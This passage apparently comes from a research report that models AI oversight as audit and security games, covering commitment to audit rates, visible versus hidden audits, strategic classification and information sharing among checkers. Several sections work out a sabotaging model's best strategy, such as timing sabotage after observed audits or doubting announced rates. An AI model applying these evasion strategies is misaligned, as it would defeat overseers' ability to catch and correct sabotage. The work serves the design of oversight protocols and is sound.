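| *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

With simultaneous moves, the row player always prefers *a*, so the column player chooses *c* and each gets 1. If the row player can commit visibly, its best strategy is an even mix of *a* and *b*, which makes the column player willing to choose *d* and gives the row player an average of 2.5. If the column player doesn't see the commitment and still expects *a*, it chooses *c*, and the same mix gives the row player only 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by playing *a*.

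Korzhyk and colleagues found that this dilemma disappears in many *security games*, where a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Protecting the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the payoffs need not be zero-sum. If any resource that can cover a group of targets can instead cover any part of that group, then every optimal strategy for a defender whom the attacker observes is also an equilibrium strategy for one whom the attacker doesn't observe. The defender can therefore use such a strategy without knowing how much the attacker has seen.

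The one-task game is not in this class, because auditing honest work makes the overseer worse off, but it has nearly the same property. Letting the model observe the overseer's rule changes how the model behaves, but only raises the best audit rate from 1/2 to just above 1/2.

The property often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues tested computer-generated games of this kind and found that the best announced strategy was fairly often not an equilibrium strategy when the attacker couldn't observe it. An AI model working through thousands of tasks could sabotage many of them, so an overseer can't assume that the single-target result applies.

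### Does the commitment have to be visible?

Commitment normally works because the other side sees it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the first mover's advantage vanishes if there is even slight noise in what the other side observes. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which both players choose S or C:

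| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

With simultaneous moves, the leader plays C because it gives a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower then plays C too, and the leader gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower's best reply is S, and the leader gets 5.

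Now suppose the follower's signal is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will dismiss a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But the leader could then switch to C and get 6, so both playing S can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomisation has both players choosing C, the same outcome as if the follower saw no signal.

An overseer who announces an audit rate is similarly tempted to audit less often than announced. If the model trusts the announcement and treats any sign of missing audits as noise, the overseer can save 0.1 on each audit it skips without changing the model's behavior. A model that understands this has reason to doubt the announcement.

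van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small, and they gave a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. With 1% noise in the example above, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower plays S after a signal of S, and after a signal of C it still plays S about 49% of the time. The leader averages about 4.99, almost the full 5. Bagwell had noted this equilibrium himself, and Turocy's calculations show that it survives until the signal's accuracy drops below 75%, at which point the leader still gets 4.5.

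*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reply to games with any number of leaders and followers. For almost all payoffs, if the noise is small, there is an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes that sequential reasoning predicts without noise. Exceptions can arise when payoffs tie.

Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium people will play, so Huck and Müller tested a similar game on students in Berlin in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998). They gave 40 students each a version with no noise, 1% noise or 10% noise. Each student played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. To create the noise, leaders hid their choices inside envelopes and drew numbered chips to decide whether the signal written on the outside would be true.

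With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose the commitment action in the first round and 19 of 20 did in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In another session with 10% noise and ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders chose it in each of the last three rounds. Bagwell's equilibrium requires followers to ignore the signal, but followers who saw the commitment signal ignored it in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned to rely on most followers taking the signal at face value.

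These results suggest that, among experienced people, commitment still gives leaders an advantage despite some noise. They are weaker evidence about AI models, since the leaders kept their advantage only because followers trusted a signal they might have dismissed if they had reasoned strictly.

A cost of observing the leader's action can damage commitment as much as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that, in many standard games, even a small cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the action at all. A follower who can predict the action won't incur a cost to check it, so the leader has no reason to stick to an action that only works if the follower checks. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, and the mistakes that reduce their payoffs more are less common.

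An overseer who relies on deterrence therefore needs the model to be able to verify, with little effort, that audits happen at the stated rate. Stating the rate in the model's instructions is not enough. The zero-sum argument doesn't need this condition, because it depends on the overseer's strategy and not on what the model believes about it.

### The case for moving second

Von Stengel and Zamir compare committing first with moving simultaneously. An overseer may also be able to wait and see what the model has done. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, show that waiting is sometimes better than committing. In their game, the offender chooses how much harm to do, and the enforcer can undo some of it by investigating. An enforcer who commits must choose one level of investigation for offences of every size.

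A numerical example shows how waiting can be the better choice. Suppose a model chooses an amount of sabotage *x* between 0 and 1. Its payoff is *x* − *x*²/2 if the overseer doesn't find the sabotage and 0 if the overseer finds it and repairs all the damage. Undetected sabotage reduces the overseer's payoff by *x*, and investigating with probability *p* reduces it by *p*².

If the overseer announces a single *p* in advance, the model maximises (1 − *p*)(*x* − *x*²/2). The model's best choice is *x* = 1 for any *p* below 1, so the announcement does not deter it. The overseer's best rate is then 1/2, which gives a total loss of 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

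If the overseer instead sees the amount of damage before it decides how hard to investigate, its best response is *p* = *x*/2. Because more sabotage will bring more investigation, the model limits itself to *x* = 2/3. The overseer investigates with probability 1/3 and loses 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/9 = 0.556.

Leshem and Tabbach find that when the sanction is low enough, an enforcer does better to wait for the offender to act than to commit to a level of enforcement in advance, because the offender hardly reacts to the announced level. Committing is better when the cost of extra enforcement rises slowly, because an enforcer who waited would ease off sharply in response to a slightly smaller offence, and the offender could exploit this. The condition about sanctions matters for AI oversight because a model may have little to lose by attempting sabotage if the overseer only discards the work when it finds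 sabotage.

The result depends on the enforcer being unable to commit to a rule that varies with the offence. In the numerical example, the overseer could announce that it will always investigate sabotage above some very small amount and never investigate anything smaller. The model would then stay at that small amount, and the overseer's loss would be close to 0. Committing to a flexible rule is never worse than deciding later, because the overseer could commit to the same responses it would have chosen then. But commitment may require the overseer to carry out investigations that no longer seem worthwhile.

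### When people adjust to a hidden rule

Banks and universities face a related choice about whether to publish their decision rules. *Strategic classification* is the study of how to make decisions about people who spend money or effort changing their applications to get a favourable result. The decision-maker wants to approve qualified applicants and reject the rest, and it can anticipate these changes when it sets the rule.

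Suppose the good borrowers are the applicants who start with a score of at least 60, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming a better borrower. A bank that publishes a threshold of 70 gets every decision right, because good borrowers who start below 70 raise their scores to the threshold, and applicants who start below 60 can't reach it.

If the bank hides its threshold of 70 and applicants guess 69, those who can reach 69 stop there. The bank then rejects every good borrower with an original score between 60 and 70, so a one-point error in the guess affects a ten-point range of scores. A guess of 71 does less damage because it discourages only those between 60 and 61, who think the threshold is out of reach.

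*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the error rate when applicants respond to *g*, their estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the actual rule, *f*. The firm in the model designs *f* as if applicants knew it, but keeps it hidden.

They also show that secrecy must increase errors if it changes the outcomes of more than twice as many applicants as the open rule gets wrong. Let *E* be the set of applicants whose outcomes differ depending on whether they respond to *f* or to *g*. Secrecy turns correct decisions in *E* into errors and errors into correct decisions. It can't correct more errors than the open rule makes, so the price is at least the probability of *E* minus twice the open rule's error rate.

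Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the rule secret on 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, with simulated applicants who learned the rule from examples of past decisions. Secrecy raised the classification error by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples, and still by about 4 points when they had 4,096. Secrecy can also lower the error, since applicants who misjudge the rule sometimes fail to game it.

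Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, show that revealing part of the rule can be better than revealing all of it. In one of their examples, two thirds of applicants are qualified, approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a cost of 0.75. If applicants know that the rule approves anyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified ones imitate, and the rule is right only two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that the decision-maker reveals only that the rule is either this one or one that rejects everyone, and applicants consider both equally likely. Imitation now has an expected benefit of 0.5, which is less than its cost, so nobody imitates and every decision is correct. The doubt doesn't affect qualified applicants, because they pass without changing anything.

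The decision-maker may also change its rule over time. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so older rules matter more when γ is high. They also assume that some rule would make no mistakes if applicants knew it and responded to it.

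Hiding the rule can multiply the number of mistakes by a factor on the order of (1 − γ)⁻¹, because applicants keep responding to rules that no longer apply. This factor is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If a decision-maker has long rewarded one kind of application and switches to another, the new rule outweighs all the old ones only after seven rounds when γ = 0.9, and after 69 when γ = 0.99. Until then, qualified applicants may keep sending the wrong kind of application, even though the decision-maker has already found the right rule.

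The multiplier can instead be on the order of *k*_in, the largest number of different starting profiles that can be altered to look the same. When the rule is published, applicants who can't win approval have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees the true profile of anyone it mistakenly rejects. If the rule is hidden, applicants may alter their profiles and still be rejected. The decision-maker then sees a profile that could have come from any of up to *k*_in starting profiles, so it learns less from its mistake.

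Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some settings, but only for deterministic algorithms, which always choose the same rule after the same history. Their lower bounds therefore do not cover the overseers in the audit games, who randomise. In the classification results, rejecting a qualified person also counts as a mistake, so the decision-maker has a reason to help qualified people understand the rule. An overseer has a similar reason if an honest model would otherwise waste effort guessing what the monitor will accept, but not in a zero-sum game.

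### AI oversight as a security game

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game. Similar models have helped schedule checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and assign US air marshals to flights. The proposal covers three uses of limited resources: auditing the human feedback that developers use in training, assigning reviewers to test a model in different fields, and choosing which models to use for which tasks. The attacker might be a person who corrupts training data, a malicious user, or simply the worst failure that could occur.

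Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers won't see an auditing strategy in full. They argue that assuming full visibility is conservative, because a policy that holds up under partial leakage should also hold up in milder conditions. This argument is sound for zero-sum games, where a model that knows the rule is the worst case. It is less reliable when the policy depends on deterrence. In the one-task game, an overseer who assumes the model sees the audit rate expects −0.05, but the result could be −0.111 if the model doesn't see the rate, or −0.6 if it sabotages regardless.

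An overseer using the framework would need to estimate how much harm each failure would do, which Kim and colleagues list as an open problem. They also list randomising audits that attackers can partly observe and representing tasks made up of many dependent steps. They report no experiments and leave building testbeds to future work. The proposal therefore provides no evidence on whether announcing a higher audit rate would make an AI model less likely to sabotage its work, and the gain from publishing the rule in the one-task game depends on this effect.

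## What changes when each side sees the other's moves as they happen?

Multi-step games have two extreme information patterns. Under an *open-loop* pattern, each side knows only the starting state and fixes its whole plan in advance. Under a *feedback* pattern, each side sees the current state before every move and can respond to it. For example, the game is open-loop if an overseer schedules all of the week's audits on Monday and the model never learns which tasks were audited. Most real oversight falls between these extremes, because a model may notice past audits while the overseer sees only what its audits find.

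In the three-task game, letting the model learn after each task whether the overseer audited that task lowers the guarantee from −1/3 to −1/2. In many other games, the same change makes no difference to the guarantee.

### Solving the audit game backwards

In Dresher's game, an inspector has *m* inspections available over *n* periods. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the inspected party simultaneously decides whether to violate. The inspected party can violate at most once. It can count the inspections, so it always knows how many remain.

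Write *v*(*n*, *m*) for the overseer's guarantee with *n* tasks and *m* audits left. The next task is then a two-by-two game:

| | Model is honest on this task | Model sabotages this task |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | +1 |
| Overseer does not audit | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

If the model is honest, play moves on to a shorter game, and that game's value goes in the table. The value is −1 when no audits are left, because the model sabotages freely, and 0 when there is an audit for every remaining task, because the model works honestly.

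With two tasks and one audit, if the model is honest on the first task, the overseer gets −1 if it audited that task, because the last task is then unprotected, and 0 otherwise. An overseer who audits the first task with probability *p* therefore gets, on average, −*p* if the model waits and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 if it sabotages at once. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, which gives a value of −1/3.

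Suppose there are three tasks and one audit, and the overseer audits the first task with probability *p*. If the attacker waits, the overseer's expected payoff is −1 if it has used the audit and −1/3 if it hasn't, which averages to −*p* − (1 − *p*)/3. If the attacker attacks on the first task, the overseer's expected payoff is 2*p* − 1. The overseer chooses *p* to make these two payoffs equal, which gives *p* = 1/4 and a value of −1/2.

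The overseer audits task 1 with probability 1/4. If it still has the audit, it audits task 2 with probability 1/3, and otherwise it keeps the audit for task 3. Overall, the three tasks have audit probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last task has the highest probability because a model that sees an early audit can sabotage later tasks without being caught. If each task had an audit probability of 1/3, the model could wait for the audit and sabotage the next task, or work honestly throughout if the audit had not come before task 3. That would reduce the overseer's expected payoff to −2/3.

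The model's best play is also random. It sabotages task 1 with probability 1/4, and task 2 with probability 1/3 if the overseer still has the audit. It is honest on task 3 if the audit is still to come. Once the overseer has used the audit, the model sabotages the next task. When both sides play this way, the overseer catches sabotage in 1/8 of runs and misses it in 5/8, and the model does nothing wrong in the remaining 1/4. When the model can't see audits, the overseer catches sabotage in 1/3 of runs and misses it in 2/3. Seeing the audits therefore makes successful sabotage slightly less common, but the model still gains because the overseer catches it far less often.

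Von Stengel solves the recursion for any number of tasks and audits. Let *b* be what a catch is worth to the overseer, and write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. Then

*v*(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0)*b*^*m* + C(*n*, 1)*b*^(*m* − 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)].

With ten tasks, three audits and *b* = 1, this is −84/(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) = −84/176, or about −0.477. If the model can't see the audits, the overseer audits each task with probability 0.3 and gets 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. The table gives the same comparison for other numbers of audits.

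| Audits for ten tasks | Guarantee if past audits are invisible | Guarantee if the model sees past audits | Best chance of auditing task 1 if it sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.800 | −0.818 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.400 | −0.477 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.197 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.037 | 0.48 |

Five audits are enough to make honest work the model's best choice if they are hidden, but not if the model can see them as they happen, because it can then wait to see whether the overseer runs out early.

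If a catch scores 0, the formula reduces to −(*n* − *m*)/*n*, the same value the overseer guarantees with hidden audits (−2/3 for three tasks and one audit). Being caught is then no worse for the model than honest work, so it gains nothing from knowing when to hold back. It can still wait for the audit to pass, but if the audit is equally likely to fall on any task, this works two times in three, as often as sabotaging a task at random. Visible audits therefore hurt the overseer in this game only to the extent that being caught is worse for the model than honest work.

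### Learning about missed sabotage

The recursion assumes that the overseer knows which shorter game comes next, which requires knowing whether the model sabotaged the task the overseer has just left unaudited. A real overseer usually doesn't know this, but von Stengel proved that lacking this knowledge changes neither the overseer's guarantee nor its best schedule.

If the model can sabotage only once and the overseer misses it, later audits can't change the overseer's payoff of −1. Its choices therefore matter only if the sabotage hasn't happened yet, so the overseer can act as if that were the case.

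When the model can sabotage several tasks, the overseer's optimal audit probabilities surprisingly stay the same. A catch ends the game, but the model keeps what it gained from earlier sabotage. With three tasks, one audit and up to two acts of sabotage, the model sabotages task 1 with probability 5/12 instead of 1/4, and the guarantee falls from −1/2 to −3/4. The overseer's audit probabilities are still 1/4 and then 1/3. In general, they depend on the tasks left, the audits left and *b*, but not on how many acts of sabotage the model has left, so an overseer who doesn't know that number can still play optimally. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason and found no better explanation than the algebra.

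The result requires the penalty for each attempt to be proportional to what the attempt would have gained. Suppose the penalty is always 1, but the first act of sabotage is worth 1 to the model and the second is worth 3, perhaps because it completes a theft. With two tasks and one audit left, the overseer should audit the next task with probability 1/3 if the first act is still to come and 3/7 if it has already succeeded, so the overseer would benefit from knowing whether it has.

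This is consistent with a perfect monitor raising the guarantee from −1/3 to 0, because the monitor reports sabotage while the overseer can still audit the task, whereas in von Stengel's game the overseer learns of it too late to do so. Where stored logs let an overseer audit old work, learning of sabotage late is useful again and the result no longer applies.

### When watching adds nothing

In control engineering, moves are usually amounts and not yes-or-no choices, and there the two information patterns often lead to the same play. A small example shows this. A system starts with a fault of size 1. A model adds damage *v*, and a checker then repairs an amount *u*. The overseer's loss is

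(1 + *v* − *u*)² + *u*² − *cv*².

The loss combines the damage that remains, the effort of repair, and the model's effort on sabotage, which lowers the loss. The model tries to maximise the loss. Such games are called linear-quadratic because the effects of moves add up and the terms of the loss are squares.

Let *c* = 2. A checker who sees the damage does best to repair half of it, which leaves a loss of (1 + *v*)²/2 − 2*v*². The model then chooses *v* = 1/3, the checker repairs *u* = 2/3, and the loss is 2/3. If both sides must fix their amounts in advance, the only pair of mutual best replies is the same, so the checker gains nothing from seeing the damage.

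Letting one side watch the other does not change the value of a zero-sum game if the open-loop version has an equilibrium in which both sides follow fixed sequences of moves and chance plays no part. The side that watches learns nothing it could not already predict, so it has no better reply than before. The old equilibrium therefore survives, and the value stays the same because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. The audit game has no such equilibrium, because any fixed schedule is easy to exploit. The overseer has to randomise, and a model that watches the audits learns the results of the random draws.

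The repair game moves from one case to the other as *c*, the penalty for sabotage, falls. If the model adds random variation with variance *s*² to its damage, a checker who can't see the damage loses a further (1 − *c*)*s*² on average. This is negative when *c* is above 1, so the model does better with a fixed amount of damage. When *c* is below 1, the model gains by varying the damage, and the checker's loss has no upper limit. A checker who sees the damage and repairs half of it can hold the loss to 1.5 at *c* = 0.75, and keeps it finite for any *c* above 1/2.

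Several rules for the checker can be optimal at once. At *c* = 2, any rule of the form *u* = 2/3 + *a*(*x* − 4/3), where *x* is the damage the checker finds, forms an equilibrium with *v* = 1/3 as long as *a* lies between about −0.37 and 1.37. These rules include ignoring the damage (*a* = 0) and repairing half of it (*a* = 1/2). All of them give a loss of 2/3 and differ only in what happens if the model departs from its best play. An overseer should prefer *a* = 1/2 because it is the best response to any damage the checker finds.

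Noise can also make one side's best strategy random. Başar's *Stochastic Differential Games and Intricacy of Information Structures* analyses a two-stage game much like this one, in which both players see the state through the same noisy channel. For some parameters, each player can use its strategy from the noiseless game with an estimate in place of the true state. For others this fails, and the maximising player has to randomise. Başar also recalls an earlier result in which a player who plays open-loop against an opponent with noisy observations does best by randomising.

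### How far the agreement extends

In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, a classical result says that if each information pattern has a unique equilibrium, both equilibria produce the same sequence of states. A unique open-loop equilibrium also implies a unique feedback equilibrium, but the converse fails, as in the repair game at *c* = 0.75. *More Information Is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to games with smooth but otherwise general costs and dynamics. These games may have many equilibria, and solvers can usually find only local ones, where neither side gains from a small change in its own strategy.

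They prove that every local feedback equilibrium satisfies the first-order conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium, and vice versa. These conditions require that a small change in either side's moves has no effect on the payoff, to a first approximation. Under a standard technical assumption, the result also holds when each side's moves have hard limits.

The repair game illustrates why. A model that adds damage also changes how much the checker repairs. But the checker already repairs the amount that minimises the loss, so a slight change in the repair hardly affects the loss. The model is trying to maximise that same loss, so to first order it gains nothing by steering the checker's response.

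Gupta and colleagues also state that feedback equilibria meet the open-loop second-order conditions, which distinguish a maximum from a minimum. The repair game at *c* = 0.75, whose feedback equilibrium is *v* = 2 and *u* = 1.5, is a counterexample. If the checker commits to repairing 1.5 regardless of the damage, *v* = 2 gives the lowest loss of any *v*, so it is the model's worst choice. The proof drops the requirement that the checker's repair respond to the damage, but *v* = 2 was the model's best choice only because of that requirement. The first-order result still holds, but an overseer can't rely on it to replace a reactive check with a fixed one and keep the same guarantee.

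The paper's title refers mainly to computation. Open-loop equilibria take much less computation to find, so the paper proposes using them as candidates for feedback equilibria. This is reasonable for a pursuit between two vehicles, but it doesn't help with audits, where the choice is whether to audit and the best strategy assigns a probability to each option.

### When the payoffs are not opposed

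*The Role of Information in Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Pachter and Pham, 2012) contrasts zero-sum games with games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed. In the second kind, open-loop and feedback play generally lead to different moves and payoffs.

Changing the model's payoff in the repair game is enough to produce a difference. Let the overseer's loss be (1 + *v* − *u*)² + *u*², and let the model's payoff be 2(1 + *v* − *u*) − *v*², which is twice the remaining damage minus the model's own effort. The model's payoff no longer has a term for the effort the repair takes.

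| | Damage added | Amount repaired | Overseer's loss | Model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fix their amounts in advance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The checker sees the damage first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.25 |

When the checker reacts by removing half of any extra damage, the model gains less from adding it, so it adds less. Both sides end up better off. In the zero-sum version, the model had no reason to hold back, because making the checker work harder was as good for it as leaving damage behind. The same mechanism made waiting better than committing in Leshem and Tabbach's enforcement game. Here too, the improvement is a prediction about a model with particular goals.

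### Upper and lower values

So far each side has been a single decision maker that remembers what it has seen and done. Game theorists call this *perfect recall*. An overseer made up of several people and tools may lack it, because one reviewer may not know what another saw or chose, and the minimax theorem can then fail.

Suppose a model sabotages one of two tasks, and an audit finds the sabotage only if two checkers both examine that task. The overseer gets +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. If the checkers share a coin toss that the model can't see, they can use it to pick one task to examine together. They then catch the sabotage half the time, which guarantees the overseer an average payoff of 0.

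If the checkers must choose separately, their best strategy is for each to toss a coin. Both check the sabotaged task with probability 1/4, so the overseer can guarantee only 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. If the model had to announce its odds of sabotaging each task first, both checkers could go to the likelier one. The model's best choice would then be even odds, for an expected result of 0.

The max-min of −1/2 is the *lower value* of this game, and the min-max of 0 is its *upper value*. An overseer who is maximising can guarantee only the lower value, because reaching the upper value would require knowing the model's odds. For an overseer who minimises a loss, as in the repair game, the guarantee is instead the upper value of the loss. A designer who uses the wrong value would overstate the protocol's safety.

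Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, study the general problem using a model in which both players' actions affect how a state changes over time, and each player has some shared and some private information. If both players have perfect recall, the upper and lower values are equal, however unevenly the information is divided.

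To calculate the values, they imagine that each player hands over to a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator picks a rule that tells the player how to act on whatever private information it has. They then let the coordinators see all the rules chosen earlier, which makes it possible to solve the game backwards from the last step. The values of the enlarged game satisfy

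true lower value ≤ calculated lower value ≤ calculated upper value ≤ true upper value.

The calculation is exact if the true values are equal. Otherwise, the figure it gives a maximising overseer may be higher than anything the overseer can guarantee.

The two values are also equal when one player knows everything the other knows and also knows the full state. The method then gives an equilibrium strategy for the better-informed player. In AI oversight this would often be the model, for instance if it could read every log. The overseer would learn from the calculation what it can guarantee, but would still have to find the strategy that achieves it.

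### When a later checker does not know what an earlier one saw

Checkers who share a goal can lose a great deal by not sharing information, even without an opponent. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) gives the standard example. Control engineers knew that the best rules are linear for linear systems with normally distributed noise and squared costs. Witsenhausen pointed out that the proof assumed a *classical information pattern*, in which all actions taken at a given time use the same data and nobody forgets anything.

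In the counterexample, a random quantity *x* has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An early station observes *x* exactly and can shift it, for a penalty of *k*² times the square of the shift. A late station does not observe *x* itself, only the shifted quantity through noise with standard deviation 1. It subtracts its best estimate of the shifted quantity without penalty, and the square of the remainder is added to the total penalty.

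If the late station knew *x*, it could subtract *x* while the early station did nothing, and the cost would be 0. When it doesn't know *x*, the early station can help by making the quantity easier to read, for example by shifting every positive *x* to σ and every negative *x* to −σ. If σ is large compared with the noise, the late station can almost always tell which of the two values it is observing.

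| Arrangement for *k* = 0.2 and σ = 5 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The late station knows *x* | 0 |
| It has only its noisy reading, and both use the best linear rules | 0.96 |
| It has only its noisy reading, and the early station shifts *x* to 5 or −5 | 0.404 |
| It has only its noisy reading, and both use a much better rule found by computer | 0.167 |

The last figure is an earlier numerical result that *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) uses as a benchmark. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but could not find it. As *k* shrinks with *k*σ held at 1, the two-point rule's cost stays near 0.404 while the best linear rule's cost approaches 1.

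Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, settled when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every *k*. For larger σ, they are optimal only when *k* reaches a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows and is about 1.98 at σ = 5. Below the threshold, the early station's best rule falls outside a very broad class of formulas that includes every function built from finitely many polynomial pieces. Simple rules may still come close to the optimal cost.

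An early checker in an oversight team is in a similar position when it edits or annotates work before passing it on, because its changes affect both the work and what the next checker can infer. A designer who optimises each check separately would miss the second effect. The early checker could encode what it saw in its edits, but a shared record would usually be simpler.

The advantage of signalling also depends on how the designer measures performance. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, used the worst case, the largest ratio of output to disturbance, instead of the average, and found that linear rules are then optimal. Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, places the problem in a family of teams and zero-sum games with the same information structure, and shows that linear rules are optimal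 for some objectives but not others. An overseer therefore can't tell from the information structure alone whether linear rules will be enough.

### What current algorithms can compute

When both sides of a zero-sum game have private, noisy observations, each has to estimate the state, the other side's estimate of the state, the other side's estimate of that estimate, and so on. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) avoids this regress for linear systems with normal noise and quadratic costs by assuming that each player takes the other's estimate to be the same as its own.

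The algorithm alternates between a forward pass, which works out how the players' estimates develop if their strategies are fixed, and a backward pass, which works out the best strategies if the method of estimation is fixed. It repeats the two passes until the results stop changing. The two problems can't be solved separately, as they can with a single controller, because each player's moves also affect what the other believes.

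Guan and colleagues used a pursuit game to compare the method with a slower one that puts no limit on the chain of estimates. The two methods' objective values differed by about 1% when both players had equally good sensors, and by less than 10% when one player had far better sensors. With unequal sensors, the strategies could differ substantially.

These figures are approximate equilibrium costs, not max-min guarantees against everything an opponent might do. The algorithm considers only linear strategies and assumes that both players know the system, the costs and the quality of each other's sensors. In the test closest to AI oversight, the pursuer, who is trying to keep the cost low, saw almost nothing and the evader saw almost everything. The faster method put the cost at 3.86 and the slower one at 4.02, so the approximation made the pursuer's position look about 4% better than it was.

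## Does a guarantee survive an opponent that learns from earlier answers?

A model that works under the same overseer for months can learn from every task the overseer has accepted, rejected or audited. Computer scientists study this kind of learning with *online algorithms*, which must respond to each request before they know the next one. A randomised online algorithm can have a very strong guarantee against an opponent that fixes all its requests in advance, but a much weaker one against an opponent that can base each request on earlier responses.

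### Three opponents

The usual measure of an online algorithm is its *competitive ratio*. An opponent makes requests, and both the algorithm and the opponent must serve them, each at some cost. The algorithm has ratio *c* if, whatever the opponent requests, the algorithm's expected cost is at most *c* times the opponent's, plus a constant.

Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, compare three opponents. All of them know how the algorithm works, but they have different information about its random choices:

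- An *oblivious* opponent writes the whole list of requests before the algorithm starts, then serves them at the lowest possible cost.
- An *adaptive online* opponent sees the algorithm's earlier responses before choosing each request. It has to serve that request at once, before it sees the algorithm's response.
- An *adaptive offline* opponent also sees the earlier responses, but it serves all the requests at the end, when it knows the full list.

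In terms of the audit game, the oblivious opponent knows the rule but never sees a draw, and the other two see every past draw. If the algorithm is deterministic, all three are equally strong, because anyone who knows the algorithm can predict its responses.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that randomisation gives no advantage against the adaptive offline opponent: if a randomised algorithm achieves ratio *c* against it, so does some deterministic algorithm. The proof treats requests and responses as a game in which both sides see every move. If the opponent had a plan that prevented every deterministic algorithm from achieving *c*, the same plan would work against any randomised algorithm, since a randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. So if a randomised algorithm achieves *c*, the opponent has no such plan, and after every request there is some response that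 still leaves it without one. A deterministic algorithm can achieve *c* by always choosing such a response.

They also proved that guarantees against the two weaker opponents multiply. If algorithm G has ratio *c* against adaptive online opponents and algorithm H has ratio *d* against oblivious ones, then G has ratio at most *c* × *d* against adaptive offline opponents. To see why, let H serve the opponent's requests. G's cost is at most *c* times H's cost, and H's cost is at most *d* times the lowest cost possible in hindsight, because the requests don't depend on H's random choices.

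The result on randomisation shows that a deterministic algorithm exists, but in some games no computer program could run it. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020), in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries*, show that the result need not hold when several separate machines run the algorithm. That setting is closer to an oversight team whose members see different things.

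Random audits can still help when the model sees past audits. In the three-task game, every fixed schedule guarantees only −1, and randomising raises the guarantee to −1/2. Randomising helps because the overseer must decide whether to audit without knowing whether the model has sabotaged the task, whereas an online algorithm sees each request before it responds.

### Sixty-four memory slots

Memory paging shows how much the opponent's information matters. Suppose a computer has 64 page slots of fast memory and a larger slow memory. When a program requests a page that is not in fast memory, a page fault occurs, and the computer has to load that page and evict another if the slots are full. The competitive ratio compares an algorithm's number of faults with the fewest possible for the same requests. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 64, and evicting the least recently used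 page achieves 64.

*Competitive Paging Algorithms* (Fiat, Karp and colleagues, 1991) analyses a randomised alternative called the marking algorithm. The algorithm marks each page the program requests, and when it needs space it evicts a random unmarked page. If all 64 pages in fast memory are marked when a fault occurs, it erases the marks and starts a new phase.

Suppose the program uses 65 pages, so exactly one is always missing from fast memory. A phase begins with a request for the missing page, and the algorithm evicts one of the other 64 at random. An oblivious opponent doesn't know which. Its next request for a new page hits the gap with probability 1/64, the one after that with probability 1/63, and so on. Over a phase with 64 different pages, the expected number of faults is

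1 + 1/64 + 1/63 + … + 1/2 ≈ 4.74.

Someone who knew the requests in advance could manage with one fault per phase, so the ratio is 4.74. An opponent that sees the contents of fast memory can request the missing page every time. The algorithm then faults 64 times per phase, while one fault would still be enough with advance knowledge of the requests, so the ratio rises to 64.

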